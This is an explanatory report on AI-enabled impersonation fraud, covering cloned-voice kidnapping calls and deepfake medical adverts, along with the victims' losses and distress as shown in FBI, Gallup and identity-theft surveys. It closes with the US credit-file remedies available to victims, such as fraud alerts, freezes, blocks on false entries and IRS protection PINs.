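# Redress and Recovery for Victims of AI-Enabled Fraud and Impersonation

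## What AI impersonation does, and to whom

In AI-enabled impersonation fraud, a criminal obtains money, access or information by using artificial intelligence to pose as a real person or organisation. Much of it relies on synthetic media, meaning audio, images or video that AI has generated or altered, such as a cloned voice on the telephone, a fabricated colleague on a video call, or an advertisement in which a well-known doctor seems to recommend a cream. The fraud can harm both the deceived payer, who sends money or gives access, and the impersonated person, whose voice, face, name or account the criminal uses. Redress for either of them means returning money, correcting records, removing content and providing support.

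On the morning of 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from a local number. Del Mastro (2026) told a US Senate committee in *The Worst Day of My Life* that a man asked whether her daughter had panic attacks, and then she heard her daughter's voice, crying and apologising. The man claimed that a Mexican drug cartel was holding the daughter and wanted $20,000. He kept Del Mastro on the line for five and a half hours, sending her, and later her husband too, from shop to shop to wire money for cash collection in Mexico. He listened in while they stood at the counters. About four hours in, the voice came back to say sorry and "I love you". The couple had sent $5,400 by the time the man said the daughter was waiting outside a supermarket. She was not there. Del Mastro rang her and learned that she had been at work all day.

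### The person who pays and the person whose voice it is

Del Mastro does not expect to recover the money she lost, but the trauma was worse. According to Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026), she told the senators months later that she was still "completely traumatized". Her daughter Sarah lost no money, but she was also harmed, because somebody used a copy of her voice, or something very like it, to terrorise her parents.

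People deceived into paying often feel ashamed and less trusting afterward. In interviews for Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), which covers scams of every kind, a woman who had paid a deposit on a fake rental listing described her depression, explaining that her ex-husband had trusted her with his share of the money. Another victim was afraid to buy her daughter's birthday earrings from a different website. About 73% of the affected people Gallup surveyed reported harm to their mental health or wellbeing.

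An impersonated person can be harmed without ever speaking to the criminal. The surgeon David Amron (2026), who treats lipedema, a chronic disease that mostly affects women, testified on the same day as Del Mastro, 29 July 2026, at the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) hearing. In 2025 patients began to send his office a video that appeared to show him endorsing a "miracle" lipedema cream. The makers had taken real footage from his YouTube channel and added an AI-generated face and voice for his colleague Karen Herbst, along with fake celebrities and stolen media logos. Several of his own patients bought the product. His staff reported the advertisements to Meta, and the websites to domain registrars and search engines, but for eleven days a new version appeared whenever one came down. Versions have resurfaced since. Amron's main complaint is that the criminals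 used his reputation to exploit his patients' trust, and that some patients may now delay real care or doubt their doctors.

Others have described the same kind of damage. One voice actor quoted in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) feared that audiences would mistake poor synthetic performances for his own work. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) reports that the actor Erica Lindbeck deleted her Twitter account after an AI-generated video imitated the voice she gives a video-game character. The video was not a fraud, but it harmed her as a fraudulent one would have. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) documents AI-generated content claiming that police had arrested the financial expert Martin Lewis for promoting a cryptocurrency platform, a story likely to draw in people who trust him. A criminal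 who also has someone's personal details can commit identity theft, creating false accounts and debts in that person's name.

The harms to the two victims overlap when they belong to the same family. In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, who lives near Tampa in Florida, handed $15,000 in cash to a driver after hearing what she took to be her daughter sobbing about a car accident. According to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*, April Munroe, the daughter who was impersonated, filed the police report and set up an online appeal to recover her mother's money. Munroe wrote that the trauma her mother and son went through made her nauseous.

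### The study behind the term "dual victimisation"

*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) describes scams that imitate a relative as dual victimisation, because the older adult loses money and the relative "unknowingly has their likeness used to cause harm". The researchers ran six focus groups in February and March 2025 with 37 people aged 70 to 94, all residents of one independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. In sessions of about an hour, the groups discussed AI, online safety and scams in which a caller imitates a family member.

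Most participants knew of such scams. Some doubted that a fake voice could be good enough, and one "couldn't believe" that they would fall for such a thing, which may help explain why victims feel ashamed. Those who had lost money to fraud before were more afraid. Participants described three defences, all of which relied on younger relatives and most of which had a weakness. One grandson advised ignoring unknown callers, but that meant missing urgent medical messages. Ringing the relative directly works only if the relative picks up, and Del Mastro's caller countered this defence by warning her that if the line dropped she would not see her daughter again. Code words and family questions work well once a person is suspicious. When one woman asked a supposed grandson which of her three grandsons he was, he hung up. But a good enough fake may never arouse suspicion.

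The study provides little evidence about victims. It concerns prevention and barely covers what anyone needs afterwards. Its sample comes from a single facility, and the only people involved from the generation whose voices the criminals copy were the young members of the research team. LaRubbio and colleagues brought the idea of dual victimisation to the groups rather than finding it in the data, and they leave the views of young people to future work. The term is useful for identifying a person whom fraud statistics tend to miss, but how badly impersonated relatives suffer, and for how long, remains largely unstudied. The best evidence so far is testimony like Amron's and Munroe's.

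### Why a good fake produces a payment the victim made

Whether a deceived payer gets the money back depends heavily on who gave the instruction to pay. A payment is unauthorised if someone makes it without the customer's authority, for example by stealing a password and emptying the account. If the customer sends the money personally, the payment is authorised, even if they were deceived into sending it. This is usually called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the payer pushes the money out. Refund rights are usually strong for unauthorised payments and weaker for authorised ones, though Britain now makes payment firms refund many deceived payers. The exact boundary depends on each country's statutes.

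The rationale for the difference is that a bank controls the passwords, codes and device checks that protect an account, so it seems fair that the bank should pay when a thief gets past them. In an authorised payment, the checks correctly confirmed that the customer was giving the instruction.

A convincing fake deceives the customer instead of attacking the bank's defences, so the customer passes every check honestly. Brightwell withdrew her own money at her own bank, and the caller had told her not to mention what it was for. In 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Arshad (2026) recounts in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* that the worker had suspected an email scam at first, but the familiar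 faces settled his doubts.

The audio needed to clone a voice is easy to get. Arshad cites a test by the security firm McAfee in which three seconds of speech were enough to produce a clone with an 85% match to the speaker. When the US organisation Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products in March 2025, four let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio, and the only safeguard was a box to tick confirming that they had the legal right to do so.

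Voice cloning can also lead to unauthorised payments. Some banks recognise customers by voice, and voice actors in the PRAC3 study worried about that. If a clone fooled the bank itself, the payment would be unauthorised and would come out of the impersonated person's account. That person would have a stronger claim to a refund than a mother whom a clone tricked into sending money. The bank would probably bear the loss in the first case, and the mother in the second.

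No statistics yet measure how far synthetic media have shifted losses toward payments that victims send themselves, but the shift is a reasonable inference from how these frauds work. Such payments are already common. In Gallup's survey of 5,173 US adults, the victim personally sent the money in 49% of the scams that respondents described from 2025. In 66% of all the scams, the victim recovered nothing.

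A refund would help Del Mastro, but she also needs support. Content removal would do nothing for her, because the voice existed only on a telephone line. Amron's position is nearly the opposite, since even if every patient who bought the cream got her money back, a new version of the advertisement could go up the next day. Payment law has little to offer Amron or Sarah, because neither has a transaction to dispute.

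### Counting a fraud that hides its method

The main official count comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's public reporting site for online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* puts the year's total at 1,008,597 complaints and about $20.9 billion in losses. AI was mentioned in 22,364 complaints (2.2%), which accounted for $893 million in losses (4.3%). The average loss in an AI-related complaint was just under $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. People aged 60 and over filed about one in seven of the AI-related complaints and bore nearly two-fifths of the losses. The FBI had not published such figures before, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there are no earlier figures to compare them with.

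The FBI's breakdown by type of crime accounts for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints and $799 million of the losses, but the pattern is clear enough:

| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints referring to AI | Losses in those complaints | Losses in all complaints of this type | AI-related share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0m | $8,648.6m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | $3,046.6m | 1.0% |
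| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0m | $929.3m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | $797.9m | 0.9% |
| Identity theft | 460 | $1.6m | $185.8m | 0.9% |

Investment fraud dominates, often with invented celebrity endorsements. Calls like the one to Del Mastro, which the FBI calls "distress" scams and files under confidence fraud, account for a little over $5 million. AI turns up in only 135 of 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments. A cloned voice seems well suited to this fraud, but criminals may rarely need one, or victims may not notice when AI is used.

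The figures cannot show which, because the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. The count can overstate AI impersonation, since a complaint about a fake "AI trading" scheme would qualify even if no synthetic media was involved. It can also understate AI impersonation, because a victim who never suspected AI has no reason to mention it. In Del Mastro's case, ABC News's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (Leib, 2026) calls the AI "suspected", but her own written statement never mentions AI. She wrote, in capitals, that it was her daughter's voice, and a complaint in those words would not meet the FBI's definition.

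The FBI suspects that its count of AI-related fraud is too low. It compares the $632 million of AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall and concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That is plausible, but the gap is evidence of it only if AI was used in the scams behind much of the remaining losses, which the comparison does not establish. The better argument is that a fake succeeds by passing as real, so the most successful fakes are the least likely to be counted. The number of AI-related complaints could therefore fall as fakes improve.

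In Gallup's survey, about 12% of the scams that respondents described involved AI or a deepfake, as far as they knew, though Gallup also warns that victims may not detect it. The figure is not directly comparable with the FBI's 2.2%, whose denominator includes extortion threats and phishing emails that cost the recipient nothing. Still, 12% of the 15 million adults who Gallup estimates lost money to a scam in 2025 would be about 1.8 million people, roughly eighty times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI. Most of that gap is probably due to underreporting, since victims or their households reported only about 13% of scams to federal police or the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. The Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026), from the same Senate hearing, puts the true cost of online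 scams of all kinds at between 7 and 25 times the reported $21 billion.

Impersonated people are even harder to find in these numbers, because loss totals measure what payers lost. Identity theft and harassment or stalking are the AI-related categories closest to what an impersonated person would report. Together they account for 1,223 complaints and $3.1 million in losses, about a third of one per cent of the AI-related total.

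## What surveys of identity-theft victims show

Identity theft is the closest crime to AI impersonation that researchers have studied long enough to know what happens to victims afterwards. In both, a criminal uses someone's identity, often without contacting them, and the victim may hear about it from somebody else. Two kinds of source give findings that seem hard to reconcile. In a government survey of the US population, most victims clear up their problems within a day, but among people who ask a non-profit for help, debt, depression and unresolved cases are common.

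### Most victims recover quickly, but millions do not

Every few years, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics adds questions about identity theft to its national crime survey. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (2023), which appears to cover the latest wave, reports that about 23.9 million people, or 9% of US residents aged 16 or over, had been victims in the previous twelve months. About 59% of the victims had a financial loss, and losses totaled $16.4 billion. According to *Nearly One Tenth of U.S. Population Were Identity Theft Victims in Year*, a National Criminal Justice Association digest of the bureau's results, about 56% of victims spent a day or less resolving financial or credit problems, 67% contacted a card company or bank, and only 7% told the police.

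Recovery is usually quick because most cases are simple. For 76% of victims, the latest incident involved a single type of existing account, such as a credit card. The bank can refund the charge, cancel the card and send a new one. Thieves do more damage when they open a new account in the victim's name. The average direct loss in those cases was $3,430, compared with $620 for credit card misuse.

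In these surveys, a loss can include money the victim later got back. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2014* (Harrell, 2015), an earlier report for the bureau, counts everything the offender obtained, even if a bank later repaid it, plus side costs such as legal fees. By that definition, about 65% of victims in 2014 reported a loss. Only 14% of victims were out of pocket by a dollar or more, and about half of those lost less than $100. People tricked into paying do much worse, since in most of the scams in Gallup's survey the victim recovered nothing. The surveys differ in date and design, but the contrast is consistent with the weaker refund rights for authorised payments.

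If 56% of victims needed a day or less in 2021, the 44% with harder cases would still number about 10.5 million. The bureau also found that 10% of victims were severely distressed, which would be about 2.4 million people.

Some people with harder cases turn to the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that advises victims for free. Its *2026 Trends in Identity Report* covers 9,253 cases from 6,188 people in the year to March 2026, or about one person for every 3,900 victims in the bureau's 2021 count. About 12% of the cases were requests for information from people who had not confirmed any crime. Of the 6,188 people, 25.6% had two or more incidents and 6% had four or more.

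One incident often leads to another. Account takeover, in which a criminal gains control of an existing account, affected 18% of people with one incident and 80% of those with four or more. A criminal who controls someone's email or phone account can reset their other passwords and intercept alerts about new loans.

The two sources are compatible because they cover different groups of victims. Somebody whose bank spotted a strange charge and refunded it has little reason to ring a helpline, so the centre rarely hears from the typical victim. The centre warns that its callers are not a random sample, so its percentages cannot be applied to all 23.9 million victims. They do help show what a serious case involves, which the bureau's averages tend to hide.

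### Where an impersonated person fits

In 2014 the bureau counted three types of identity theft: misusing an existing account, using personal information to open a new one, and using that information for another fraudulent purpose, such as getting medical care or giving the police a false name. Sarah Del Mastro, whose voice a criminal apparently copied to frighten her mother, fits none of these, because the caller did not use any of her accounts or records. David Amron, the surgeon in the fake advertisements, might fit the last category, but its examples would be unlikely to prompt him to answer yes. Gallup counts people who lost money because a scammer deceived them, so its figures would include Deborah Del Mastro. Her daughter would appear in neither count, and Amron probably would not either.

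The closest measure of impersonation in the 2021 survey is the misuse of an existing email or social media account, which about 2% of residents had experienced. One woman told Gallup that she had received a request to borrow $60 from a friend's account, which a criminal had taken over. The friend sometimes ran short of money, so it "didn't seem off". Gallup's survey counts the woman as a scam victim, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey would count her friend as an identity-theft victim, but neither survey links the two cases. The bureau made misuse of email and social media accounts a separate category only in 2021, when it redesigned the questionnaire, so the rise in victims from 7% of residents in 2014 to 9% in 2021 may partly reflect the new questions.

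The centre's records include 200 cases closer to Amron's, in which someone had used the victim's identity in dealings with the police. This can leave an innocent person with a criminal record. About a third of these victims learned of the misuse from the police, often at a traffic stop, and 14% from a background check, frequently while applying for a job. They had no statement or account to check, much like an impersonated person such as Amron, who relied on his patients to tell him.

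Surveys have also found harm to people close to a victim. Among Gallup respondents who reported a scam in which someone else in their household had dealt with the scammer, 65% said it had still damaged their own mental health or wellbeing. This is the best available indication of how scams affect relatives, but it covers every kind of scam and does not separately measure the effect on relatives whose voices the criminals had used.

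### Poverty, race and the harder kinds of theft

Identity theft overall is more common among people with higher incomes. In 2014 it affected 11% of people in households with incomes of $75,000 or more, and 5% of those in households under $25,000. But the types that are hardest to undo are more common among the poor. Harrell found that criminals had opened new accounts or otherwise misused personal information in the names of 1.1% of people in the poorest households, compared with 0.7% in the richest. The figure was 1.0% for Black residents and 0.6% for white residents. These shares are small, but the differences are statistically significant.

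Victims of these harder types also tend to find out later and in worse ways. A bank or card company alerted 48% of people whose existing accounts a criminal had misused, but only 15% of the others. Among the others, 16% found out through trouble with a loan, government benefits or taxes, and 14% through an unpaid bill.

Poorer households then have less money to absorb the damage. In Gallup's survey, 58% of affected households earning under $80,000 a year said the scam caused severe or moderate hardship. The centre found a similar pattern among the 30% of its callers who gave their income, with those below $20,000 having the highest rate of multiple incidents, at 37%. A redress scheme that works only for people with time, savings and a helpful bank would miss many of the people who need it most.

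### Does delay cause distress?

About 36% of the victims in the 2014 survey felt moderate or severe distress. Of the victims who spent six months or more resolving their problems, 29% were severely distressed, compared with 4% of those who spent a day or less.

Slow institutions probably make victims suffer, but the comparison does not prove it, because the two groups had suffered different crimes. A day may be enough to replace a card number. Someone who needs six months is more likely to have a false loan to dispute, or several kinds of misuse at once, which would be upsetting even if every bank answered promptly. Among victims who had suffered several kinds of theft that went beyond existing accounts, 32% spent a month or more on the problem.

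Distress could also delay the resolution of a case, since an anxious or exhausted person may put off the phone calls and paperwork. A fair test would compare victims of the same crime with similar losses, some of whom happened to get a faster process, but none of these surveys allows that comparison.

The evidence that delay causes hardship is firmer. Among Gallup's scam victims who had recovered all their money, 38% still reported severe or moderate hardship. One woman living pay cheque to pay cheque got her money back after three days, but explained that three days "can mean a tank of gas to get to work".

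The centre's clients have waited far longer. The centre surveyed 197 of them in August and September 2026, alongside 1,111 members of the general public. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Shame and sleepless nights haunt scam victims* that 64% of the identity-theft victims among these clients had spent more than 40 hours trying to resolve the crime. Most still had open cases. The centre's chief executive, Eva Velasquez, called scams "an acute trauma" and identity theft "a chronic burden".

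That contrast is useful, but the centre's own data complicate it. The Identity Theft Resource Center (2026) announced the survey under a headline about the significant trauma that scams inflict compared with traditional identity theft. Its June report points to two different kinds of distress. Of 65 people who had given personal information to a scammer, 57% felt guilt or shame, compared with 33% of 52 people who had suffered an account takeover. Depression was more common among the account-takeover victims, at 56% compared with 34% of the scam victims. The groups are small, and the scam victims had not necessarily lost money. Still, someone deceived into paying may need to hear that the fraud was not their fault, while someone who has lost control of their accounts may mainly need that control back.

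### The seven people behind the 9%

In the June report, 53% of victims who reported no financial impact said that their concern had been resolved, compared with 9% of those with any financial impact and 0% of those with three or more impacts. The centre concludes that the recovery system fails people who suffer financial harm.

These percentages are based on few people. The centre reports 147 respondents, but its detailed results imply that about 139 answered the question on financial consequences. Of these, 63 reported no impact and about 76 reported some. The 9% is about seven of those 76 people, and the 53% is about 33 people. In a random sample, a gap this wide would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the respondents were volunteers, about 2% of the people who had contacted the centre, and those with an open case and a grievance may have been more willing to answer.

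The meanings of "resolved" and "financial impact" matter more than the sample size. Victims decided for themselves whether their concern was resolved. Financial impact means continuing trouble such as debt, unpaid bills or a refused loan, not the sum stolen, although the report's infographic labels the two groups as victims with and without "financial loss". A person who lost $5,400 and could still pay the bills might therefore report no impact. A person who is still being refused loans because of a false debt would report an impact, and would naturally say that the matter was unresolved. The two answers partly measure the same thing, so the finding cannot show that losing money makes a case harder to resolve.

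The finding shows that advice alone often doesn't resolve victims' problems. About 74% of the people in the financial survey had followed the recovery plan the centre gave them, and many still had debts or had gone without necessities. Some of the delay is outside a victim's control. One caller had sent a company a dispute letter, an official identity-theft report and a police report, and the company still refused to help.

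### Thoughts of self-harm

The centre has also asked victims about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, but its results vary so widely that they cannot all measure the same thing. The Identity Theft Resource Center (2025) asked its own clients and members of the public, in identical words, whether they had seriously considered self-harm as a way of dealing with the crime. The June 2026 report instead lists feeling suicidal among other emotional reactions.

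| Survey and group | People who answered | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, victims who had contacted the centre | At most about 165 | 14.4% |
| 2025, self-identified victims among the public | 401 | 67.8% |
| 2025, all members of the public surveyed | 1,033 | About 25% |
| Year to March 2026, victims who had contacted the centre | 257 | 9.7% |

The first row comes from an Identity Theft Resource Center email survey with a 4% response rate. The centre had helped 4,122 people that year and emailed a sample of the victims among them, so at most about 165 people replied, and 14.4% is at most 24 people. The 9.7% in the last row is 25 people. The 2026 report covers three months after the crime rather than up to twelve, which the centre gives as one reason for the difference. The centre's earlier results for people who had contacted it were 10% in 2022 and 16% in 2023. With samples this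 small, chance alone could move the figure by several points from one year to the next.

The figure of 67.8% for victims who seriously considered self-harm is not believable as an estimate for victims in general. It comes from a group of 401 victims, according to TechNewsWorld's *Rising Identity Crime Losses Take a Growing Emotional Toll*. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Scam Victims Have Considered Self-Harm* reports that the share of all consumers who said they had considered self-harm rose by 20 percentage points in a single year. Nothing about identity crime changed enough in that year to explain the rise. A quarter of adults nationwide would be more than 60 million people. In Gallup's survey, which used a national probability sample, only 28% of the people affected by a scam called the effect on their mental health very negative, so it is hard to see how more than twice that share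 could have seriously considered self-harm. Careless answers in an online questionnaire may explain some of the gap.

The centre instead argues that its clients are better off because they sought help, while other victims cope alone. That may be partly true, but the comparison does not establish it, because the two groups differ in many other ways. The centre's 2026 data also suggest the opposite kind of selection. People who had sought emotional support were less likely to have a resolved case (20%) than those who had not (40%), which the centre attributes to people with the worst cases being the ones who look for support.

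Roughly one in ten to one in six of the people who contacted this organisation and answered its surveys reported such thoughts. Nobody has a reliable figure for other victims. Even the lower figure is high enough that anyone who takes reports from victims should know how to respond and where to refer them.

### Repeat fraud and the search for help

Victims are often hit again, although surveys define this differently. In 2014, 21% of identity-theft victims had more than one incident within the year. Gallup found that 24% of adults had been scammed as adults and 10% more than once, so about two in five victims were repeat victims. More than half of the victims in GASA's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), a survey of 3,110 adults by an anti-scam alliance, had experienced repeat scams. The Identity Theft Resource Center's repeat-victim figure of 25.6% may include several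 results of one theft, such as an emptied account followed by a false loan. Linked thefts also need a different remedy from new scams, because securing an email account can stop a chain of thefts but not a call from a new scammer.

In a recovery scam, a criminal defrauds a past victim again by offering to help get the lost money back for a fee. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes a widower named Simon who lost $800,000 in a scam involving a fictitious woman he met online. He still had to repay $185,000 in loans, and he owed tens of thousands of dollars in tax on money he had withdrawn and lost. He tried to report the crime to the local police and the FBI, but nothing came of it. Another scammer then offered to connect him with the Secret Service in exchange for more money.

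It is unclear how common recovery scams are. Pogorelec reports that 78.9% of the general-public scam victims in the 2026 survey had paid a third party that promised to recover money, repair their credit or catch the scammer. The centre counts all these services as recovery scams, but some credit-repair firms are genuine, even if they are poor value. The share also looks far too high for much the same reasons as the self-harm figure.

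In the same group, 87.9% said they had asked an organisation for help and received no response. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026) reports better, though still poor, results from a national survey that Gallup carried out by web and post in January and February 2026. Of the victims who reported a scam, 30% were satisfied with the outcome and 53% were dissatisfied. Satisfaction was higher among those who went to a bank (34%) than among those who went to a payment app or a federal agency (19%), though only 59 respondents had gone to an agency. Gallup's funders include banks, telecoms firms and Meta, all of which have an interest in how governments share out the cost of scams.

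### What people ask for during and after a scam

Surveys ask victims to look back and limit them to the answers on offer. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what people wrote online while they were seeking help, sometimes in the middle of the scam. The researchers, who all worked with Google, collected 637,600 posts from 134 Reddit communities, dating from December 2023 to December 2024. A language model selected 13,800 that seemed to be requests for help with scams. In a test, the model had caught 98% of the genuine requests, but about a third of the posts it selected were something else, so people checked the posts by hand. The final set contained 405 posts covering 12 types of scam.

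Chanenson and colleagues sorted the requests into four kinds: sensemaking, which is help in working out what was happening; guidance on what to do next; therapeutic help with feelings; and external action, in which somebody else steps in. They then placed these needs on a timeline that runs from preventing and watching for scams, through the scam itself, to recovery. They argue that help should match the stage a person has reached.

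Deborah Del Mastro's case shows why the stage matters. During the call, she most needed help making sense of what was happening. After she reached her daughter, she needed advice on whom to tell and someone who could stop any transfer not yet collected. She also needed therapeutic help for her lasting trauma. A leaflet on spotting fake voices would have been useful only before the call.

Posts to a public forum cannot show how many victims want each kind of help. The study covers people who use Reddit, write about what happened and suspect that something is wrong, and the team chose posts for variety rather than to represent all victims. It also left out identity theft and account compromise, so its evidence is about people who were tricked into paying. Nobody has done a similar study of people who were impersonated.

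### What victims need afterwards

Taken together, the evidence points to seven needs, some of them much better documented than others.

1. Speed. The data support this. A family that eventually gets its money back can still go short while it waits. Nobody has measured how much distress a faster process would prevent.
2. Money. The data support this most strongly for deceived payers, who usually recover nothing. Most identity-theft victims end up with little or no loss of their own.
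3. Corrected records. The data support this for people whose details a criminal used to open accounts, get work or deal with the police. Lenders had refused credit to 29% of those who answered the centre's financial survey, and 15% could not get a checking account. A person whose cloned voice deceived a relative may have no false record to correct.
4. One place to report. The data support this in part. Gallup found that 65% of US adults would not know where to report a $5,000 scam loss, and 58% of those whose household scam went unreported blamed uncertainty about where to go. Nobody has tested whether a single reporting point would get victims better results.
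5. Removal of fakes. None of these surveys measured this. They contain no figures on how long a deepfake stayed online, how many people saw it, or what it did to the impersonated person's work and relationships. The case for this need rests on testimony such as Amron's.
6. Emotional support. The data show widespread distress, and only 32% of the people in the centre's emotional survey had sought support for it. The surveys do not establish which kinds of support help, or how someone feels while a fake of them is still circulating.
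7. Protection from repeat fraud. The data show that repeat fraud is common, though not exactly how common. They cover people whom criminals deceived or stole from more than once. No survey has counted how often criminals reuse the same person's cloned voice or face on new victims.

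## Credit freezes and the repair of records

US law does more to help identity-theft victims correct their records and report the crime in one place than it does to meet their other needs. These protections centre on the credit file, a record of a person's debts and repayments that lenders check before granting credit. Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep these files. Since 2003 Congress has given victims a series of rights against the bureaus and the businesses that supply them with information.

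A woman might learn from a debt collector that somebody has opened a credit card in her name and run up a balance. She then has to stop the thief from opening more accounts, get the false debt off her file and find out how it happened, and each of these involves a different right.

### The identity theft report

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advises victims to first call the card company's fraud department and ask it to close or freeze the account. They should then place a fraud alert, order their credit reports, and report the theft at IdentityTheft.gov, the FTC's website for victims. Their strongest rights depend on making that report.

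The website turns her answers into an official identity theft report and a personal recovery plan. She can also print pre-filled letters to credit bureaus, businesses and debt collectors, according to *Identity theft*, a Department of Veterans Affairs guide. The site has advice on tax, medical, child and more than thirty other types of identity theft. An FTC booklet warns that anyone who does not create an account must print or save the documents straight away, because they cannot retrieve them later.

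A web form has this much legal force because lying on it is a crime. Federal law defines an identity theft report as an official complaint, filed with a law-enforcement body or another agency the FTC accepts, that exposes the filer to criminal penalties if it is false. Victims used to need a police report as well. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), which represents the credit bureaus, dates the end of that requirement to an FTC announcement in April 2017. The change matters because few victims go to the police.

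Easier reporting also makes false reports easier. A person who really owes money, or a credit-repair firm acting for them, can claim that a thief ran up the debts. CDIA points out that the FTC recognised this danger when it first proposed its definition of an identity theft report. It also quotes the FTC's inspector general, who warned in September 2021 that complaints from the first half of that year showed signs of possible fraudulent use of the website. CDIA has an interest in stressing abuse because its members have to act on these reports, but the inspector general does not. The abuse also harms honest victims. One reader commented under the FTC's advice in 2024 that some companies assume the victim is trying to get out of paying.

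### Alerts and freezes

Most of the deadlines and proof requirements below are in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. The exception is the tax PIN, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs separately.

| Right | What the victim must provide | Who must act, and by when | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fraud alert | Proof of identity and a good-faith suspicion of fraud | The credit bureau she contacts, which must tell the other two | One year, renewable |
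| Extended fraud alert | Proof of identity and an identity theft report | The credit bureau she contacts, which must tell the other two | Seven years |
| Credit freeze | Proof of identity | Each bureau separately, within one business day of a phone or online request or three of a letter | Until she lifts it |
| Block on false entries | Proof of identity, an identity theft report, a list of the entries and a statement that they are not hers | Each bureau she asks, within four business days | Indefinitely, unless the bureau finds grounds to rescind it |
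| Copies of business records | A written request, proof of identity and, if the business asks, a police report and affidavit | The business that dealt with the thief, within 30 days | Not applicable |
| Tax PIN | Proof of identity | The IRS | One year, after which the IRS issues a new one |

A lender that sees an initial fraud alert must use reasonable procedures to confirm who is applying. If the victim left a telephone number, the lender must call it or take other reasonable steps to verify her identity. Under the stricter extended alert, the lender must reach her in person or by a contact method she has chosen, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. An extended alert also removes her for five years from the lists companies use to send unsolicited credit offers.

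Because the lender makes the call, a criminal with a clone of her voice would also need control of her telephone number. Some criminals get that control, and 5.3% of the account takeovers reported to the Identity Theft Resource Center in the year to March 2026 involved a mobile-phone account.

A credit freeze bars a credit bureau from disclosing the frozen file to a new lender, who may then treat the application as incomplete. Anyone can get a freeze, whether or not they have been a victim, and freezes have been free nationwide since September 2018. Parents can freeze the file of a child under 16. If the child has no file, the bureau must create a record to freeze.

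A credit freeze is less convenient than a fraud alert. The FTC's *Fraud Alerts & Credit Freezes* explains that a victim must contact all three credit bureaus to place a freeze, but only one to place an alert. She must also have the freeze lifted whenever she wants to borrow, though a bureau must lift it within an hour if she asks by phone or online.

It makes sense to have both a freeze and an alert. A freeze does not apply to companies where she already has an account, so her card company can still check her file when someone asks for a higher credit limit. An alert covers requests for higher limits and extra cards. The FTC recommends an alert even for people who have already frozen their files.

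### Removing what the thief left behind

Neither tool removes a false debt. The woman has to identify each entry in her credit reports that came from the thief and send each bureau the list with her identity theft report. Under the U.S. Code's *Block of information resulting from identity theft* (2024), the bureau then has four business days to block those entries and must promptly tell the company that supplied them. According to the CFPB, a creditor that has received this notice can no longer send the debt to a collector. If a collector already has the debt, she can demand the creditor's name and the amount, according to TransUnion's *Fraud Victim Rights*.

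The block is the most powerful part of the system because one document can reach the bureau, the lender and, through the lender, the collector. But a bureau can refuse or undo the block if it reasonably decides that the victim requested it in error, misrepresented the facts, or obtained goods, services or money from the transaction.

The last of these grounds would probably exclude many deceived payers. A person persuaded by a criminal to take out a loan and send the proceeds abroad did receive the money, even if only briefly. A block would have done little for the widower Simon, who was left with loans to repay after a romance scam, because the debts were in his own name and were not false entries.

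The bureaus have a poor reputation for correcting files. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reports that 5 million people complained to the CFPB about the three bureaus in 2025 (NCLC, 2026). That figure covers every kind of error, including files that mix up two people and files that list living people as dead, so it doesn't measure how often a bureau misses the four-day deadline or wrongly refuses a block.

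To find out how the thief got the card, the woman can ask the card company for the application and transaction records. The FTC's *FCRA 609(e) (15 U.S.C. § 1681g(e))* sets out this right in full. The right applies to any business that gave the thief credit, goods or services or took payment from them. The business must send the records free of charge to her or to a police officer she names. The FTC tells businesses that an officer with her authorisation does not need a subpoena.

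In practice, this right to a business's records is weaker than the right to a block. The business can insist on a police report, which victims no longer need for IdentityTheft.gov. It does not have to keep any records beyond those it would ordinarily keep. If the business ignores a victim's request, she cannot sue for damages under the provisions that cover most other breaches of the credit-reporting law, so she depends on a regulator to act.

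### The tax PIN

A thief who has a victim's Social Security number can also file a tax return in her name and collect a refund. To guard against this, the IRS issues identity protection PINs, six-digit numbers known only to the IRS and the taxpayer. If a return uses her Social Security number without the right PIN, the IRS rejects it if it was filed electronically and checks it more closely if it was filed on paper. Any taxpayer who can prove their identity may request a PIN, and the IRS issues a new one each year.

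An IRS Identity Protection PIN prevents almost all false tax returns in a victim's name. Such returns made up 85% of the 159 cases of IRS misuse that the Identity Theft Resource Center recorded. The PIN does not stop someone from using the victim's Social Security number to get a job, because employers do not ask for it.

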